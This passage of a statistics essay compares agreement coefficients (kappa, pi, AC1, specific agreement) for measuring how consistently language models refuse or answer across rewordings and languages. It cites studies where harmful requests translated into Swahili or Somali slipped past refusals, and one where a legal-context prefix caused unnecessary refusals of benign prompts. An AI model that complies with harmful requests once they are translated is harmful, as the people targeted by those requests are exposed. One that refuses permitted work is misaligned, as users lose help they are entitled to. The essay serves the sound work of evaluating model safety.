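*FAQ/kappa/magnitude*, a help page on the statistics wiki of the CBU, a research unit in Cambridge, lists the full scale: 0 is "poor", values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". The S index in the example is at the top of the "substantial" band. One more matching request would raise it to 0.82 and make it "almost perfect" too.

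The labels are the same whichever chance term is used, so a reader who sees only "almost perfect agreement" can't tell whether the model was very consistent or the evaluator chose a lenient coefficient. An evaluator could also calculate several coefficients and report only the most favorable. To prevent this, Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting it with raw agreement, the base rates and at least one alternative coefficient.

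When an evaluator records several behaviors for each answer, the chance term also affects how much each behavior counts toward the overall score. Menzner and Leidner showed that when raters can give one item several labels, the combined coefficient is an average of the coefficients for the individual labels, each weighted by 1 minus its chance agreement. Suppose an evaluator records whether a model refuses, which it does half the time, and whether it mentions a helpline, which it does 5% of the time. With pooled frequencies, refusal gets 84% of the weight. With AC1 it gets 36%, so the overall score mostly reflects agreement about the helpline. The S index weights both equally.

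### A fixed baseline in practice

Evaluators of language models still use fixed baselines like that of the S index. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether ten models apply a concept the same way when they produce something and when they judge it. In one test, a model writes an invalid example of a concept. For "second cousin", the prompt gives the illustration of a woman who calls her mother's sister her second cousin. The same model then says whether its text is an invalid example, and a "yes" counts as agreement. The study ran 3,951 trials across twelve tests and 491 concepts.

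Mancoridis and Hitzig corrected for chance so that they could compare tests with different formats. They set chance agreement at 1/2 for ten tests with a yes-or-no judgment, and at 1/4 and 1/5 for two tests in which the model had to solve a multiple-choice question it had rewritten. The average corrected score over all models was 0.89 for recognizing their own valid examples and 0.67 for recognizing their own invalid ones. It was −0.08, slightly below chance, when models had to give a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then confirm that the reasoning was incomplete.

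The fixed baseline doesn't account for a model that tends to say yes. "Yes" was the consistent answer in all ten yes-or-no tests, even the one with invalid examples, where the question was "Is the following text an invalid example". A model that always answered "yes" to these questions, whatever the text, would get a perfect score of 1. One that did so 83% of the time would score 0.66, the same as the average over all twelve tests in the medical part of the study.

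Agreement varied widely from test to test, so the models were not just saying yes. Mistral Large, for instance, confirmed only 28% of its own invalid examples, for a score of −0.44. But the tests can't show how much of a high score comes from a tendency to agree. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this tendency endorsement bias and acknowledge that separating it from consistency needs more work.

The evaluator could solve this problem by changing the questions, but not by choosing another coefficient. One answer in each pair never varies, because the study assumes that the model produced what the prompt asked for. Cohen's chance agreement is then the rate at which the model says yes. That rate is also the observed agreement, so kappa is 0 at any rate below 100%. At 100%, kappa is undefined, while AC1 would give the model a perfect score for always saying yes. If the evaluator instead asked "Is this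 a valid example?" about equal numbers of valid and invalid examples, a model that always said yes would be right about half of them and have a kappa of 0.

The problem could affect the study's main finding, that more consistent models are more prone to mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig measured how often models repeated 215 errors that clinicians had confirmed in medical conversations with AI. Models with higher consistency scores repeated more of these errors, even after allowing for accuracy on medical exam questions. The relationship held between models but not between concepts within one model. A general tendency to say yes would also differ between models, so the finding may partly reflect agreeableness rather than a stable grasp of concepts.

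### A test with known right answers

In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) tested seven measures on real human judgments, whereas most arguments about chance terms rely on algebra or invented tables. More than 300 people in 53 cities in Asia, Europe and North America judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which judgments were right.

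The screens showed two, four, six or eight bars. The longest was between one and eight pixels longer than the second longest, and any others were so short that people would rarely choose them. Someone who couldn't see the difference would therefore guess between the two longest. Zhao and colleagues reasoned that two guessers are as likely to agree on the right bar as on the wrong one, so there should be one lucky agreement on the right bar for every agreement on the wrong one. They therefore defined true chance agreement as twice the share of wrong agreements, and true reliability as raw agreement minus that figure. If two people agreed on the right bar 70% of the time and on the wrong one 5% of the time, raw agreement would be 75%, chance agreement 10% and true reliability 65%.

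The judgments yielded 9,950 pairs, each consisting of two people's judgments of the same item. From these, the researchers assembled 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs. The sessions covered every combination of three factors: the number of categories (four levels), the difficulty (eight levels) and the skew, meaning how unevenly the right answers were distributed (50–50, 75–25 or 99–1). Each of the 96 combinations had four sessions. The sessions used 38,400 pairs in total, so each pair appeared about four times on average and the sessions weren't independent.

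True reliability averaged 0.555. In the table, the squared correlation shows how well each measure predicted which sessions were more reliable, and the average error shows how far the measure was from the true value in a typical session.

| Measure | Squared correlation with true reliability | Average error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
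| S index | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Square root of the S index | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Scott's pi | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Raw agreement, the only uncorrected measure, was the best predictor. AC1 had the smallest average error relative to the true values, while kappa, pi and alpha ranked last on both prediction and average error. The average error matters when researchers compare a score with a fixed threshold. Some authorities recommend a threshold of 0.67 or 0.80, and in the example of the hundred requests, AC1 would meet both while alpha would meet neither.

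Skew explains much of kappa's poor result. As the right answers went from evenly distributed to a 99–1 split, average kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04, although true reliability stayed near 0.55. The S index and AC1 rose too much with the number of categories. Between two and eight categories, the S index went from 0.40 to 0.64 and AC1 from 0.47 to 0.66, while true reliability rose only from 0.54 to 0.58. The S index came so close to the true average partly because its underestimates with two categories offset its overestimates with more.

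Difficulty did change people's behavior. Between the easiest and the hardest comparisons, true reliability fell from 0.82 to 0.14 and true chance agreement rose from 0.02 to 0.38. But the chance term stayed at 0.26 for the S index, rose only from 0.15 to 0.19 for AC1, and fell from 0.63 to 0.51 for kappa. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the standard corrections suit raters who guess deliberately and as much as they can, whereas real people guess reluctantly, when they can't see the answer. They recommend that new coefficients estimate chance agreement from task difficulty.

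### Do language models guess?

The experiment is good evidence against using kappa without thinking, but its definition of reliability gives raw agreement an advantage. Under that definition, raw agreement is true reliability plus chance agreement. Chance agreement averaged only 13 percentage points, so raw agreement was bound to be close to true reliability. The usual formula for chance-corrected agreement divides by 1 minus chance agreement, which the definition doesn't, so even a coefficient with a perfect chance term would have overestimated true reliability. With the average figures, it would have given 0.555 / 0.87 = 0.64 instead of 0.555. This mismatch can't explain kappa's low correlation, however, because kappa changed with skew when true reliability did not.

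A more serious limit for consistency tests is that the raters had no reason to favor an answer. Zhao and colleagues told them nothing about how the right answers were distributed and varied the distribution at random, so an uneven spread of answers reflected the bars rather than a habit of the raters. Kappa and pi subtract so much when answers are uneven because a habit could have produced the matches, but the experiment contained no such habits. The researchers suggest a follow-up with raters who have expectations, and they mention machine raters as a subject for future work.

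Language models can strongly favor one response whatever the input. Gemma-3-1b-pt, the small Google model that was highly consistent across languages but no more accurate than guessing, probably did. Zhao and colleagues suggest subtracting about 15 points from raw agreement to get a rough estimate of reliability. But two wordings that each draw a refusal 90% of the time, regardless of the request, would agree 82% of the time by chance and still score 67% by that rule.

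The definition also requires right answers, which many questions about values don't have. When they exist, it treats every agreement on a wrong answer as luck. That is reasonable for two strangers judging bars, but a language model may have a misconception that it repeats under every wording. Suppose a model gives the same answer to every wording of a question, and 40% of its answers are wrong. By Zhao and colleagues' definition, its true reliability would be 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. That makes no sense as a measure of consistency, because the model never changed an answer.

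Gwet divides answers into those a rater knows and those a rater guesses, as do Zhao and colleagues. For a language model, "guessing" can mean at least two things. Its answer may vary when the evaluator repeats the same prompt, because the software picks words at random according to the model's probabilities. Or the model may have a default, such as refusing or choosing option A, that it uses when the content doesn't settle the answer. The model can give this default every time, even though the default is unrelated to the question.

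An evaluator can measure the first kind directly by running each prompt several times, which is more informative than inferring randomness from the overall refusal rate, as AC1 does. Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of their trials five times each, and on average 92% of a trial's runs gave its most common result. Repetition can't reveal a default, so to detect one the evaluator needs questions to which the default is the wrong answer, such as harmless requests in a test of refusals.

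## Base rates: why high agreement can go with a low kappa

When one answer is much more common than the other, high agreement can go with a low kappa, or even a negative one. In the example of the hundred requests, the answers matched on 90, yet kappa was only 0.45. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this effect in 1990 as the first of two paradoxes of kappa.

The effect is easiest to see when raw agreement stays fixed and only the base rate of refusal changes. In each of the three tests below, a model answers 100 requests in two wordings, and its answers differ on ten of them, five in each direction. The counts in the last two rows come from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), which compares several measures on tables like these.

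| Base rate of refusal | Refused in both wordings | Refused in one only | Complied in both | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 85 | 10 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 95% | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

When both wordings have the same base rate p, the usual formula can be rearranged:

kappa = 1 − (share of mismatches) / (2p(1 − p))

The denominator is the share of mismatches that unrelated answers would produce. For 100 requests, that is 50 mismatches at a base rate of 50%, 18 at 90%, and 9.5 at 95%. Ten mismatches are therefore a fifth of the number expected by chance at a base rate of 50%, more than half of it at 90%, and slightly above it at 95%.

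Gwet gives a more extreme table. Two raters check 125 people for a trait. Both find it in 118 people, only the first rater finds it in 5, only the second finds it in 2, and they never agree that it is absent. They agree on 94.4% of people, but Scott's pi is −0.03.

That negative value rests on very little evidence. The first rater called two people negative and the second called five people negative, so the expected overlap by chance was less than a tenth of a person. If one person had been in both groups, agreement would have risen only to 96.0%, but pi would have jumped to 0.27. An evaluator whose model complied with only a handful of requests has equally little evidence, however many requests the test contained.

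### Kappa as a share of variance

The cause becomes clearer when each item has its own tendency to draw a refusal. Suppose the evaluator picks a wording at random, and item i then draws a refusal with probability tᵢ. Suppose also that two wordings of the same item have nothing in common beyond this probability. Their answers match if both are refusals or neither is, which happens with probability

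tᵢ² + (1 − tᵢ)² = 1 − 2tᵢ(1 − tᵢ)

The average of the tᵢ is the base rate p. Averaging tᵢ(1 − tᵢ) over all items gives p(1 − p) − Var(t), where Var(t) is the variance of the tᵢ, a measure of how much the items differ. Observed agreement is therefore

observed agreement = 1 − 2p(1 − p) + 2Var(t)

Chance agreement with pooled marginals is 1 − 2p(1 − p), so the difference between the two is 2Var(t). The room left above chance is 2p(1 − p). Dividing one by the other gives

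chance-corrected agreement = Var(t) / (p(1 − p))

This result builds on work by the statistician Helena Kraemer. Authors had mostly defined kappa by how it is calculated until Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, proposed defining it in terms of a population. Bloch and Kraemer published the variance formula for two raters in 1989, and Banerjee and colleagues point out that it is algebraically the same as Scott's pi.

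As in the derivation of AC1, p(1 − p) is the total variance of the answers. Corrected agreement is the share of that variance that comes from differences between items; the rest comes from wording or luck. This share is 1 when every tᵢ is either 0 or 1, meaning that the model always gives the same answer to a given item, and 0 when all items have the same tᵢ. So kappa measures how well the answers distinguish one item from another, and a model can answer very consistently but still have a low kappa if its answers barely differ between items.

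Kappa therefore depends on both the model and the test set. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 95% of the time and harmless ones 5% of the time, whatever the wording. Its responses to two wordings of the same request will match 90.5% of the time, whatever the mix of requests. But kappa is 0.81 if half the requests are harmful, 0.45 if 95% are, and 0 if all of them are. Gwet proved more generally that when raters are equally accurate on cases with and without a trait, their raw agreement doesn't depend on how common the trait is, but pi and kappa fall toward 0 as it becomes very rare or nearly universal. Banerjee and colleagues caution that a study of a group in which nearly everyone has the diagnosis may reveal little about the raters.

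A model that refuses everything has tᵢ = 1 for every item. The variance between items and the total variance are then both 0, so kappa is undefined. Because the model never complies, the test can't show whether compliance with one wording would be repeated with the other. Even when a model sometimes complies, it may not be possible to calculate an estimate. Bloch and Kraemer found that one method often gave no result in small samples, especially when the base rate was close to 0 or 1.

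A variance can't be negative, so under these assumptions the true kappa can't be either. A negative estimate, such as the −0.05 in the first table, is either due to chance in a small sample or a sign that the assumptions are wrong. For example, one wording may tend to elicit a refusal where the other doesn't.

### Paraphrasing and mistakes

The same calculation works when the behavior is answering correctly instead of refusing. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) defined *paraphrastic consistency* in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?* as the probability that a model gets two paraphrases of a problem both right or both wrong. Here tᵢ is the model's accuracy over all paraphrases of problem i, and p is its overall accuracy. Paraphrastic consistency is 1 minus twice the average of tᵢ(1 − tᵢ), the same expression as observed agreement above.

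Srikanth and colleagues compare models that all have an accuracy of 80%. One gets every paraphrase right on four problems out of five and every paraphrase wrong on the fifth, so its consistency is 1 and phrasing plays no part in its mistakes. Another gets four of the five paraphrases right on every problem. Its consistency is 0.68, the lowest possible at that accuracy, and all its mistakes may be due to phrasing. They therefore also calculate the share of the variance in correctness that comes from paraphrasing, which is 1 minus the chance-corrected agreement.

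To measure this, they collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 common-sense reasoning problems. In one type of problem, the model must decide whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely. For instance, a woman is throwing a bowling ball, the conclusion is that she is getting a strike, and the new fact is that the ball falls in the gutter first. One author checked that each paraphrase kept the logic of the problem.

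The most accurate model, a version of RoBERTa, had a paraphrastic consistency of about 0.9. That model dates from 2019, so the figure is no guide to current systems. The main finding is that consistency rose sharply with the amount of general text a model had learned from, but not with further training on the task itself. In three of the four sets of problems, the models were also more consistent on paraphrases written by other models than on those written by people, so an evaluator who uses model-written paraphrases may overestimate consistency.

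Their results also show the base-rate effect. On a group of problems about social norms, RoBERTa was right 90.7% of the time and had a consistency of 93.5%. On a group about everyday events, the figures were 78.0% and 87.4%. Paraphrasing accounts for about 39% of the variance in correctness in the first group and 37% in the second, so although mistakes on social norms were rarer, they depended on phrasing at least as much.

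### Two providers and one dominant answer

*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026), a commercial study, shows how much can depend on the choice between raw and corrected agreement. The researchers asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic for product recommendations and looked at brands that neither provider's models recommended. They classified each failure by whether the model never found the brand, found it but didn't mention it, or mentioned it without recommending it. For each combination of prompt and brand, they took each provider's most common outcome over at least three runs.

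| | Anthropic: not found | Anthropic: found, not mentioned | Anthropic: mentioned only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: not found** | 7,313 | 117 | 82 |
| **OpenAI: found, not mentioned** | 114 | 21 | 36 |
| **OpenAI: mentioned only** | 30 | 4 | 46 |

The two providers' models failed in the same way in 7,380 of 7,763 cases, or 95.1%. But each failed to find the brand in more than 96% of cases, so chance agreement is 93.0% and kappa is 0.29. Neither found the brand in 7,313 cases. In the other 450, the two matched in only 67, or 14.9%.

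Jack and colleagues report all these figures and call kappa the more honest summary of how strongly the providers agree. But they base their conclusion that the providers' failures converge mainly on the rise in agreement from 81.2% for leading brands to 99.6% for small regional ones. The skew in the totals also differs between these groups, so their argument that it would have produced the same agreement for all brands doesn't hold. Both providers' models failed to find the brand in 76.8% of the cases with leading brands and 99.6% of those with regional brands, so chance agreement rises along with observed agreement. The trend reverses in the remaining cases, where the providers matched on about 19% for leading brands and only about 5% for mid-sized ones.

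The trend does support Jack and colleagues' simpler claim that small brands nearly always fail with both providers because neither finds them. This is useful to a marketer with a small brand, but it follows from the base rates alone and would be true even if the two providers' rare exceptions were unrelated.

The study also compared successive versions of Anthropic's largest model, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, on a smaller set of prompts. They agreed on 95.2% of failures, with a kappa of 0.44. Their mismatch rate of 4.8% is almost identical to the 4.9% for the two companies' models. Kappa is higher for the Opus versions because the rarer kinds of failure were more common in the smaller set, which lowered chance agreement to about 91%. The higher kappa therefore doesn't show that the two versions agree more closely, and kappas from different sets of items are no easier to compare than raw percentages.

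### Model judges on one-sided material

Many evaluators have other models label answers or prompts, and they check these judges with the same coefficients. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five models sort 6,675 prompts from eight collections of malicious requests by whether each prompt asked for working code or for knowledge, such as an explanation of how an attack works. Some of the collections consist almost entirely of requests for code.

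On one of these, MalwareBench, pairs of judges agreed 98.9% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was −0.006. On another, RedCode, agreement was 85.0% and kappa was −0.081. Agreement was slightly lower, 83.9%, on CySecBench, which mixes the two kinds of request, but kappa was 0.664. Young and Moody also compared their panel's majority labels with those of an earlier panel that shared no judges with it. Both panels had labeled every MalwareBench prompt "code", so they agreed completely and kappa was undefined.

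Young and Moody consider kappa uninformative for the one-sided collections and recommend raw agreement there. A kappa near 0 doesn't mean the judges were confused, but raw agreement can't show that they were reading the prompts, either. In RedCode, all five judges said "code" for 100 prompts, and on each of the other 60, exactly one judge said "knowledge", so 92.5% of all votes were "code". Judges who voted "code" at that rate without looking at the prompts would agree 86% of the time, slightly more than the real judges did.

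If the 60 dissenting votes had fallen at random, about eight prompts would have received two or more of them, but none did. This could have happened because one judge had a narrower idea of what counts as code and cast most of the dissenting votes.

The best evidence that the panel can apply the distinction comes from the mixed collections. The same judges, with the same instructions, reached a kappa of 0.77 over all the prompts and 0.91 on a collection with many requests of both kinds. These results make it reasonable to trust their labels on the one-sided collections, as long as the prompts are similar.

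### Agreement on each answer

Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed a remedy in the same year that they described the paradox. Instead of a single score, they recommended one for each answer, a measure now known as *specific agreement*. For refusals it is

agreement on refusals = 2a / (2a + m)

where a is the number of items refused in both wordings and m is the number of mismatches. For compliances, the number of items with two compliances takes the place of a. The result is the probability that, if one wording draws a refusal, the other does too.

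At a base rate of 90% in the first table, agreement is 94% on refusals and 50% on compliances. If the model refuses a request in one wording, it will very likely refuse it in the other, but if it complies in one wording, there is only an even chance that it will comply in the other. Neither the raw agreement of 90% nor the kappa of 0.44 shows that compliances are less stable than refusals. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends specific agreement for a similar reason. Doctors want to know whether a colleague would make the same diagnosis, and the answer can differ for positive and negative findings.

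In the two-provider study, specific agreement is 98% for brands that the models didn't find, 13% for brands that they found but didn't mention, and 38% for brands that they mentioned without recommending. The headline figure of 95.1% therefore describes only failures to find a brand.

Specific agreement also has a level expected by chance. If two wordings each refuse 90% of requests without regard to content, a refusal in one will match a refusal in the other 90% of the time, and a compliance will match a compliance 10% of the time. The 94% for refusals is therefore only slightly above chance, while the 50% for compliances is well above it. Dividing each difference from chance by the largest difference possible gives 0.44 in both cases, which is the kappa. With two possible answers, specific agreement contains the same information as kappa and the base rate but is easier to read.

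With three or more possible answers, kappa can differ between categories. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends calculating kappa for each category as well as overall, because the overall value can hide a paradox in one category. The two providers' overall kappa is 0.29, which obscures how little they agree beyond chance on brands found but not mentioned. Kappa is 0.12 for that category, compared with 0.36 for brands not found and 0.37 for brands mentioned only.

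### Coefficients that stay high

Other statisticians prefer to replace kappa with a coefficient that doesn't fall when one answer dominates. The S index, with its fixed chance term, is 0.80 in all three rows of the first table, and AC1 rises from 0.80 to 0.88 and then 0.89.

In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) even suggest that researchers might always use AC1. They had three people classify 57 clinical trials by, among other things, whether each trial had randomly assigned individuals or whole communities to a treatment. Nearly all the classifications were "individual". Kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues consider the AC1 value the plausible one because it is in line with the observed agreement, which they report as 84.2%.

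The three evaluators used the label "community" four, zero, and six times. All three gave the same label on 48 trials (84.2%), and at least one of them chose "community" on each of the other nine. Since they used the label ten times in all, only one trial received it from two evaluators. Averaged over pairs, as AC1 requires, agreement was 89.5%. That is the better figure for estimating how often two evaluators would give a trial the same label. The kappa of 0.04 reflects how little any one evaluator's labels would help someone identify the community trials.

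Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala introduced in 1988, as another alternative. It is the sum of the squares of the two matching cells, divided by the sum of the products of the corresponding marginals. In the second and third rows of the first table it is 0.88 and 0.895, close to the raw agreement of 0.90, which they count in its favor. But if a model refused 90% of requests under each of two wordings, regardless of content, the B-statistic would be 0.80, compared with 0.25 if it refused half under each. The B-statistic therefore stays high under a skewed base rate partly because the value expected by chance rises.

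### Is the dependence on the base rate a flaw?

All these replacements assume that a measure of agreement should not fall as one answer becomes more common. Vach and Gerke (2023) argue instead, in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, that a good measure has to depend on the base rate, because the same raw agreement can be a good result at one base rate and the worst possible result at another.

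Suppose that the model's answers to two wordings match on 80 of 100 requests. If the model refuses 50 requests under each wording, the answers could have differed on every request, so 80 matches show a real connection. If it refuses 90 under each wording, it complies with only 10 under each, so the answers can differ on at most 20 requests. The 80 matches are then the fewest possible, and the model never complies with the same request under both wordings. Kappa is −0.11 in this second case, but AC1 is 0.76. The last row of the table adds this case to the three earlier ones.

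| Refused in both / in one / in neither | Raw agreement | Kappa | S index | AC1 | Agreement on refusals | Agreement on compliances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 / 10 / 45 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 85 / 10 / 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 90 / 10 / 0 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 80 / 20 / 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0 |

A value of 0.76 is "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's verbal scale. Vach and Gerke object to using that scale for AC1, because Landis and Koch made it for kappa and AC1 is usually higher. They also object to a letter in a medical journal that criticized researchers for using kappa instead of AC1. They see such calls to switch as a way of covering up the weaknesses of a rating procedure. They leave open whether AC1 might have a use of its own, with its own scale.

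Their example rules out treating AC1 as an improved kappa, but it doesn't show that kappa is the right measure for every consistency test. The model in the last row gave the same answer before and after rewording for 80 of 100 requests. An evaluator who wants to know how often rewording changes an answer needs that figure rather than the kappa of −0.11.

### Whether wording matters, and where

Much of the dispute disappears once the evaluator asks separately whether the wording changes the behavior and whether the same items trigger it in every wording. The answer to the first question is the same for the first three rows of the table, because rewording changes the model's response to ten requests in each. Raw agreement, or simply the number of changed answers, is the appropriate measure for that question.

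The rows differ widely on the second question. In the first row, the model complies with 50 requests in one wording and with 45 of those in the other wording. The corresponding figures are 5 of 10 in the second row and 0 of 5 in the third. Kappa and specific agreement on compliances measure this.

The difference matters to a developer who wants to find and fix the requests that get past a model. In the first row, a test with a single wording would find 50 of the 55 requests that succeed in at least one wording. It would find 10 of 15 in the second row and 5 of 10 in the third. When kappa is low, each new wording exposes new failures, and fixing the requests found with the first wording does little for the rest.

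If a model refused everything in the test, its behavior didn't change with the wording, but the results can't tell us whether its compliances would recur, because there weren't any. Reporting kappa as undefined is therefore accurate, and replacing it with 0 or 1 would be misleading.

To answer the second question, an evaluator needs enough examples of the rarer answer. The evaluator can get more of these by adding requests that the model sometimes accepts, but not by adding ones it always refuses. The added requests also change the base rate and therefore the kappa, so a reader needs to know how the evaluator chose the items.

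Raw agreement also depends on which requests a test includes. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, its answers to two wordings of that request will match 98% of the time, but if it refuses half the time, they will match only 50% of the time. A test with 90% of the first kind of request and 10% of the second has a raw agreement of 93%, even though answers to the second kind are no more stable than coin flips. Tests made up of blatantly harmful requests contain few of these borderline cases, where a change of wording is most likely to change the answer.

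## One-way changes in behavior between languages and wordings

Agreement coefficients are symmetric, so swapping the labels "English" and "Swahili" in a set of results does not change the score. Many safety failures, however, occur in only one direction. In all 169 of GPT-5.2's mismatches in the Swahili experiment, the model refused in English but not in Swahili. Raw agreement would have been the same if half of the mismatches had gone in the other direction.

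### The second kappa paradox

One-way changes in behavior can even raise the chance-corrected score, which is the second of Feinstein and Cicchetti's two paradoxes. The two invented tests below each contain 100 requests in variants A and B, with the same raw agreement and the same base rate of refusal.

| | Test 1: mismatches run both ways | Test 2: mismatches run one way |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in both variants | 30 | 30 |
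| Refused in A only | 20 | 40 |
| Refused in B only | 20 | 0 |
| Complied in both variants | 30 | 30 |
| Refusal rate in A and in B | 50% and 50% | 70% and 30% |
| Raw agreement | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Scott's pi | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Scott's chance term is 0.50 in both tests because it depends only on the pooled refusal rate. Cohen's is 0.50 in the first test but 0.42 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) in the second, because unrelated answers match less often when one variant mostly refuses and the other mostly complies. The observed agreement of 0.60 is further above 0.42 than above 0.50, so Cohen's kappa is higher in the second test.

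Artstein and Poesio give a formula for the difference:

kappa − pi = B × (1 − observed agreement) / ((1 − Cohen's chance term) × (1 − Scott's chance term))

B is the gap between the two chance terms, which here equals half the squared difference in refusal rates. In the second test, B is 0.08 and the formula gives 0.11. If the refusal rates differed by 10 points instead of 40, B would be only 0.005, so the paradox is large only when the shift is large and the variants often disagree.

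A small difference between kappa and pi can still matter when researchers apply a fixed threshold. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, describe two people who label 150 uses of the word "okay" and disagree on 25, always in the same direction. Kappa is 0.672 and pi is 0.663, so only kappa passes the conventional cutoff of 0.67.

Some textbook cases overstate the paradox because the base rate changes along with the direction of the disagreements. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare a table with cells of 85, 5, 5 and 5 to one with cells of 70, 10, 0 and 20. Both have 90% agreement, and kappa rises from 0.44 to 0.74. But pi, which is unaffected by direction, rises almost as much, from 0.44 to 0.73. Nearly all of the increase in kappa comes from the drop in the base rate from 90% to 75%.

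### Should a shift count as disagreement?

In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) consider the paradox a serious defect. They argue that systematic disagreement is evidence that a rating procedure is unreliable, so it should never raise the score. They recommend Krippendorff's alpha, which pools the marginals as pi does.

Hertzberg, Xu and Haber (2006) argue the opposite in *Restricted Quasi-Independent Model Resolves Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa*. They reason that raters with different tendencies are less likely to match by chance, so their matches are better evidence of something other than chance, and a good coefficient should rise. They also object that pi isn't 0 for unrelated answers if the marginals differ. If one variant refuses 90% of requests and the other 10%, regardless of content, the answers match 18%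 of the time. Kappa is then 0, but pi is −0.64.

Artstein and Poesio explain how both sides can be right with the example of an investor who consults an optimistic and a pessimistic analyst. Their advice isn't reproducible, because the two will often disagree and a different analyst might well have said something else. But when they agree on a stock, the investor has more reason to trust them than two optimists who agree. Pi measures reproducibility, and kappa reflects the extra credibility of their agreements. Di Eugenio and Glass would report both, along with the S index, but Artstein and Poesio would choose one depending on the purpose.

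In most consistency tests, the shift is the failure the evaluator is looking for. Pi or alpha is the better choice for these tests because kappa would treat a lower refusal rate in Swahili as part of the baseline. Kappa makes more sense when the evaluator expects and accepts a shift. For example, an evaluator might compare strict and lenient instructions to check whether the requests refused under the lenient instructions are also refused under the strict ones.

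### Measures that keep the direction

Pi doesn't reveal the direction of the changes, since it is 0.20 in both invented tests. The simplest measure that does is the difference between the two refusal rates, which is 0 in the first test and 40 percentage points in the second. This difference equals the number of mismatches in one direction minus the number in the other, divided by the number of items. Researchers who study rater agreement call it the bias index. A difference of 0 doesn't prove consistency, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as the 40 changed answers did in the first test.

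*McNemar's test* uses only the mismatches to check whether a difference in rates could be due to luck. If the choice of variant has no systematic effect, each mismatch is equally likely to go either way. A split of 20 to 20 is what one would expect by chance, whereas a split of 40 to 0 in either direction has a probability of about 2 in a trillion. Random variation between runs of the same prompt also tends to produce mismatches in both directions, so it can't explain such a one-sided result.

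The probability from the test doesn't measure the size of the effect. GPT-5.2's one-way split in the Swahili experiment is even less likely to arise by chance than a 40-to-0 split, but the refusal rate dropped by only 3.4 percentage points.

The two *conditional rates* are easier to interpret. Each is the share of refusals in one variant that recur in the other. In the first test, both rates are 60%. In the second, 30 of the 70 refusals in A recur in B (43%), while all 30 refusals in B recur in A. Specific agreement on refusals is the harmonic mean of the two rates, and it is 60% in both tests.

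The direction also affects what the developer should do. In both tests, a user who can try both variants will get an answer to 70 of the 100 requests. Testing variant A alone would reveal 50 of those 70 in the first test but only 30 in the second. The second problem is easier to fix, though. Making the model refuse in B whatever it refuses in A would reduce the number of requests that get through from 70 to 30, compared with 50 in the first test.

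One-way changes can also make a model too cautious. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on prompts designed to reveal unnecessary refusals, with and without a prefix about a supreme court. On sexual topics, the prefix raised the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 9% to 56% in French and from 6% to 59% in German. The increase over all five topics was significant by McNemar's test for three of the four models in both languages. Llama's French and German rates differ by only three points with or without the prefix, so comparing the two languages would not have revealed the problem.

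### Refusals lost between English and Somali

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) gives enough detail to compare all these measures on real data. Dahir, a native speaker, verified Somali translations of 100 harmful requests and sent the originals and the translations to four small open models. Another model then labeled each response as a refusal, compliance or unclear. The table shows the published refusal counts and mismatches, and the measures calculated from them. Compliant and unclear responses both count as non-refusals.

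| Model | Refused in English / Somali | Refused in English only / Somali only | English refusals that recur in Somali | Somali refusals that recur in English | Kappa | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 / 7 | 93 / 0 | 7% | 100% | 0 | −0.87 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 / 5 | 82 / 4 | 1% | 20% | −0.08 | −0.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 / 25 | 73 / 2 | 24% | 92% | −0.03 | −0.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 / 60 | 40 / 0 | 60% | 100% | 0 | −0.25 |

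McNemar's test rules out chance for all four models. Kappa is close to 0 for all four and exactly 0 for Llama and Gemma, although Gemma kept 60 of its refusals in Somali and Llama kept only 7. Pi separates the models but doesn't show which language is the weak one. The conditional rates do show this, but Aya's 20% is based on only five Somali refusals.

Llama, Aya and Qwen usually produced Somali responses too garbled or irrelevant to classify, so most of the lost refusals did not become harmful help. Aya complied with 17 requests in English but only 4 in Somali. Dahir therefore describes the result as a gap in explicit refusal.

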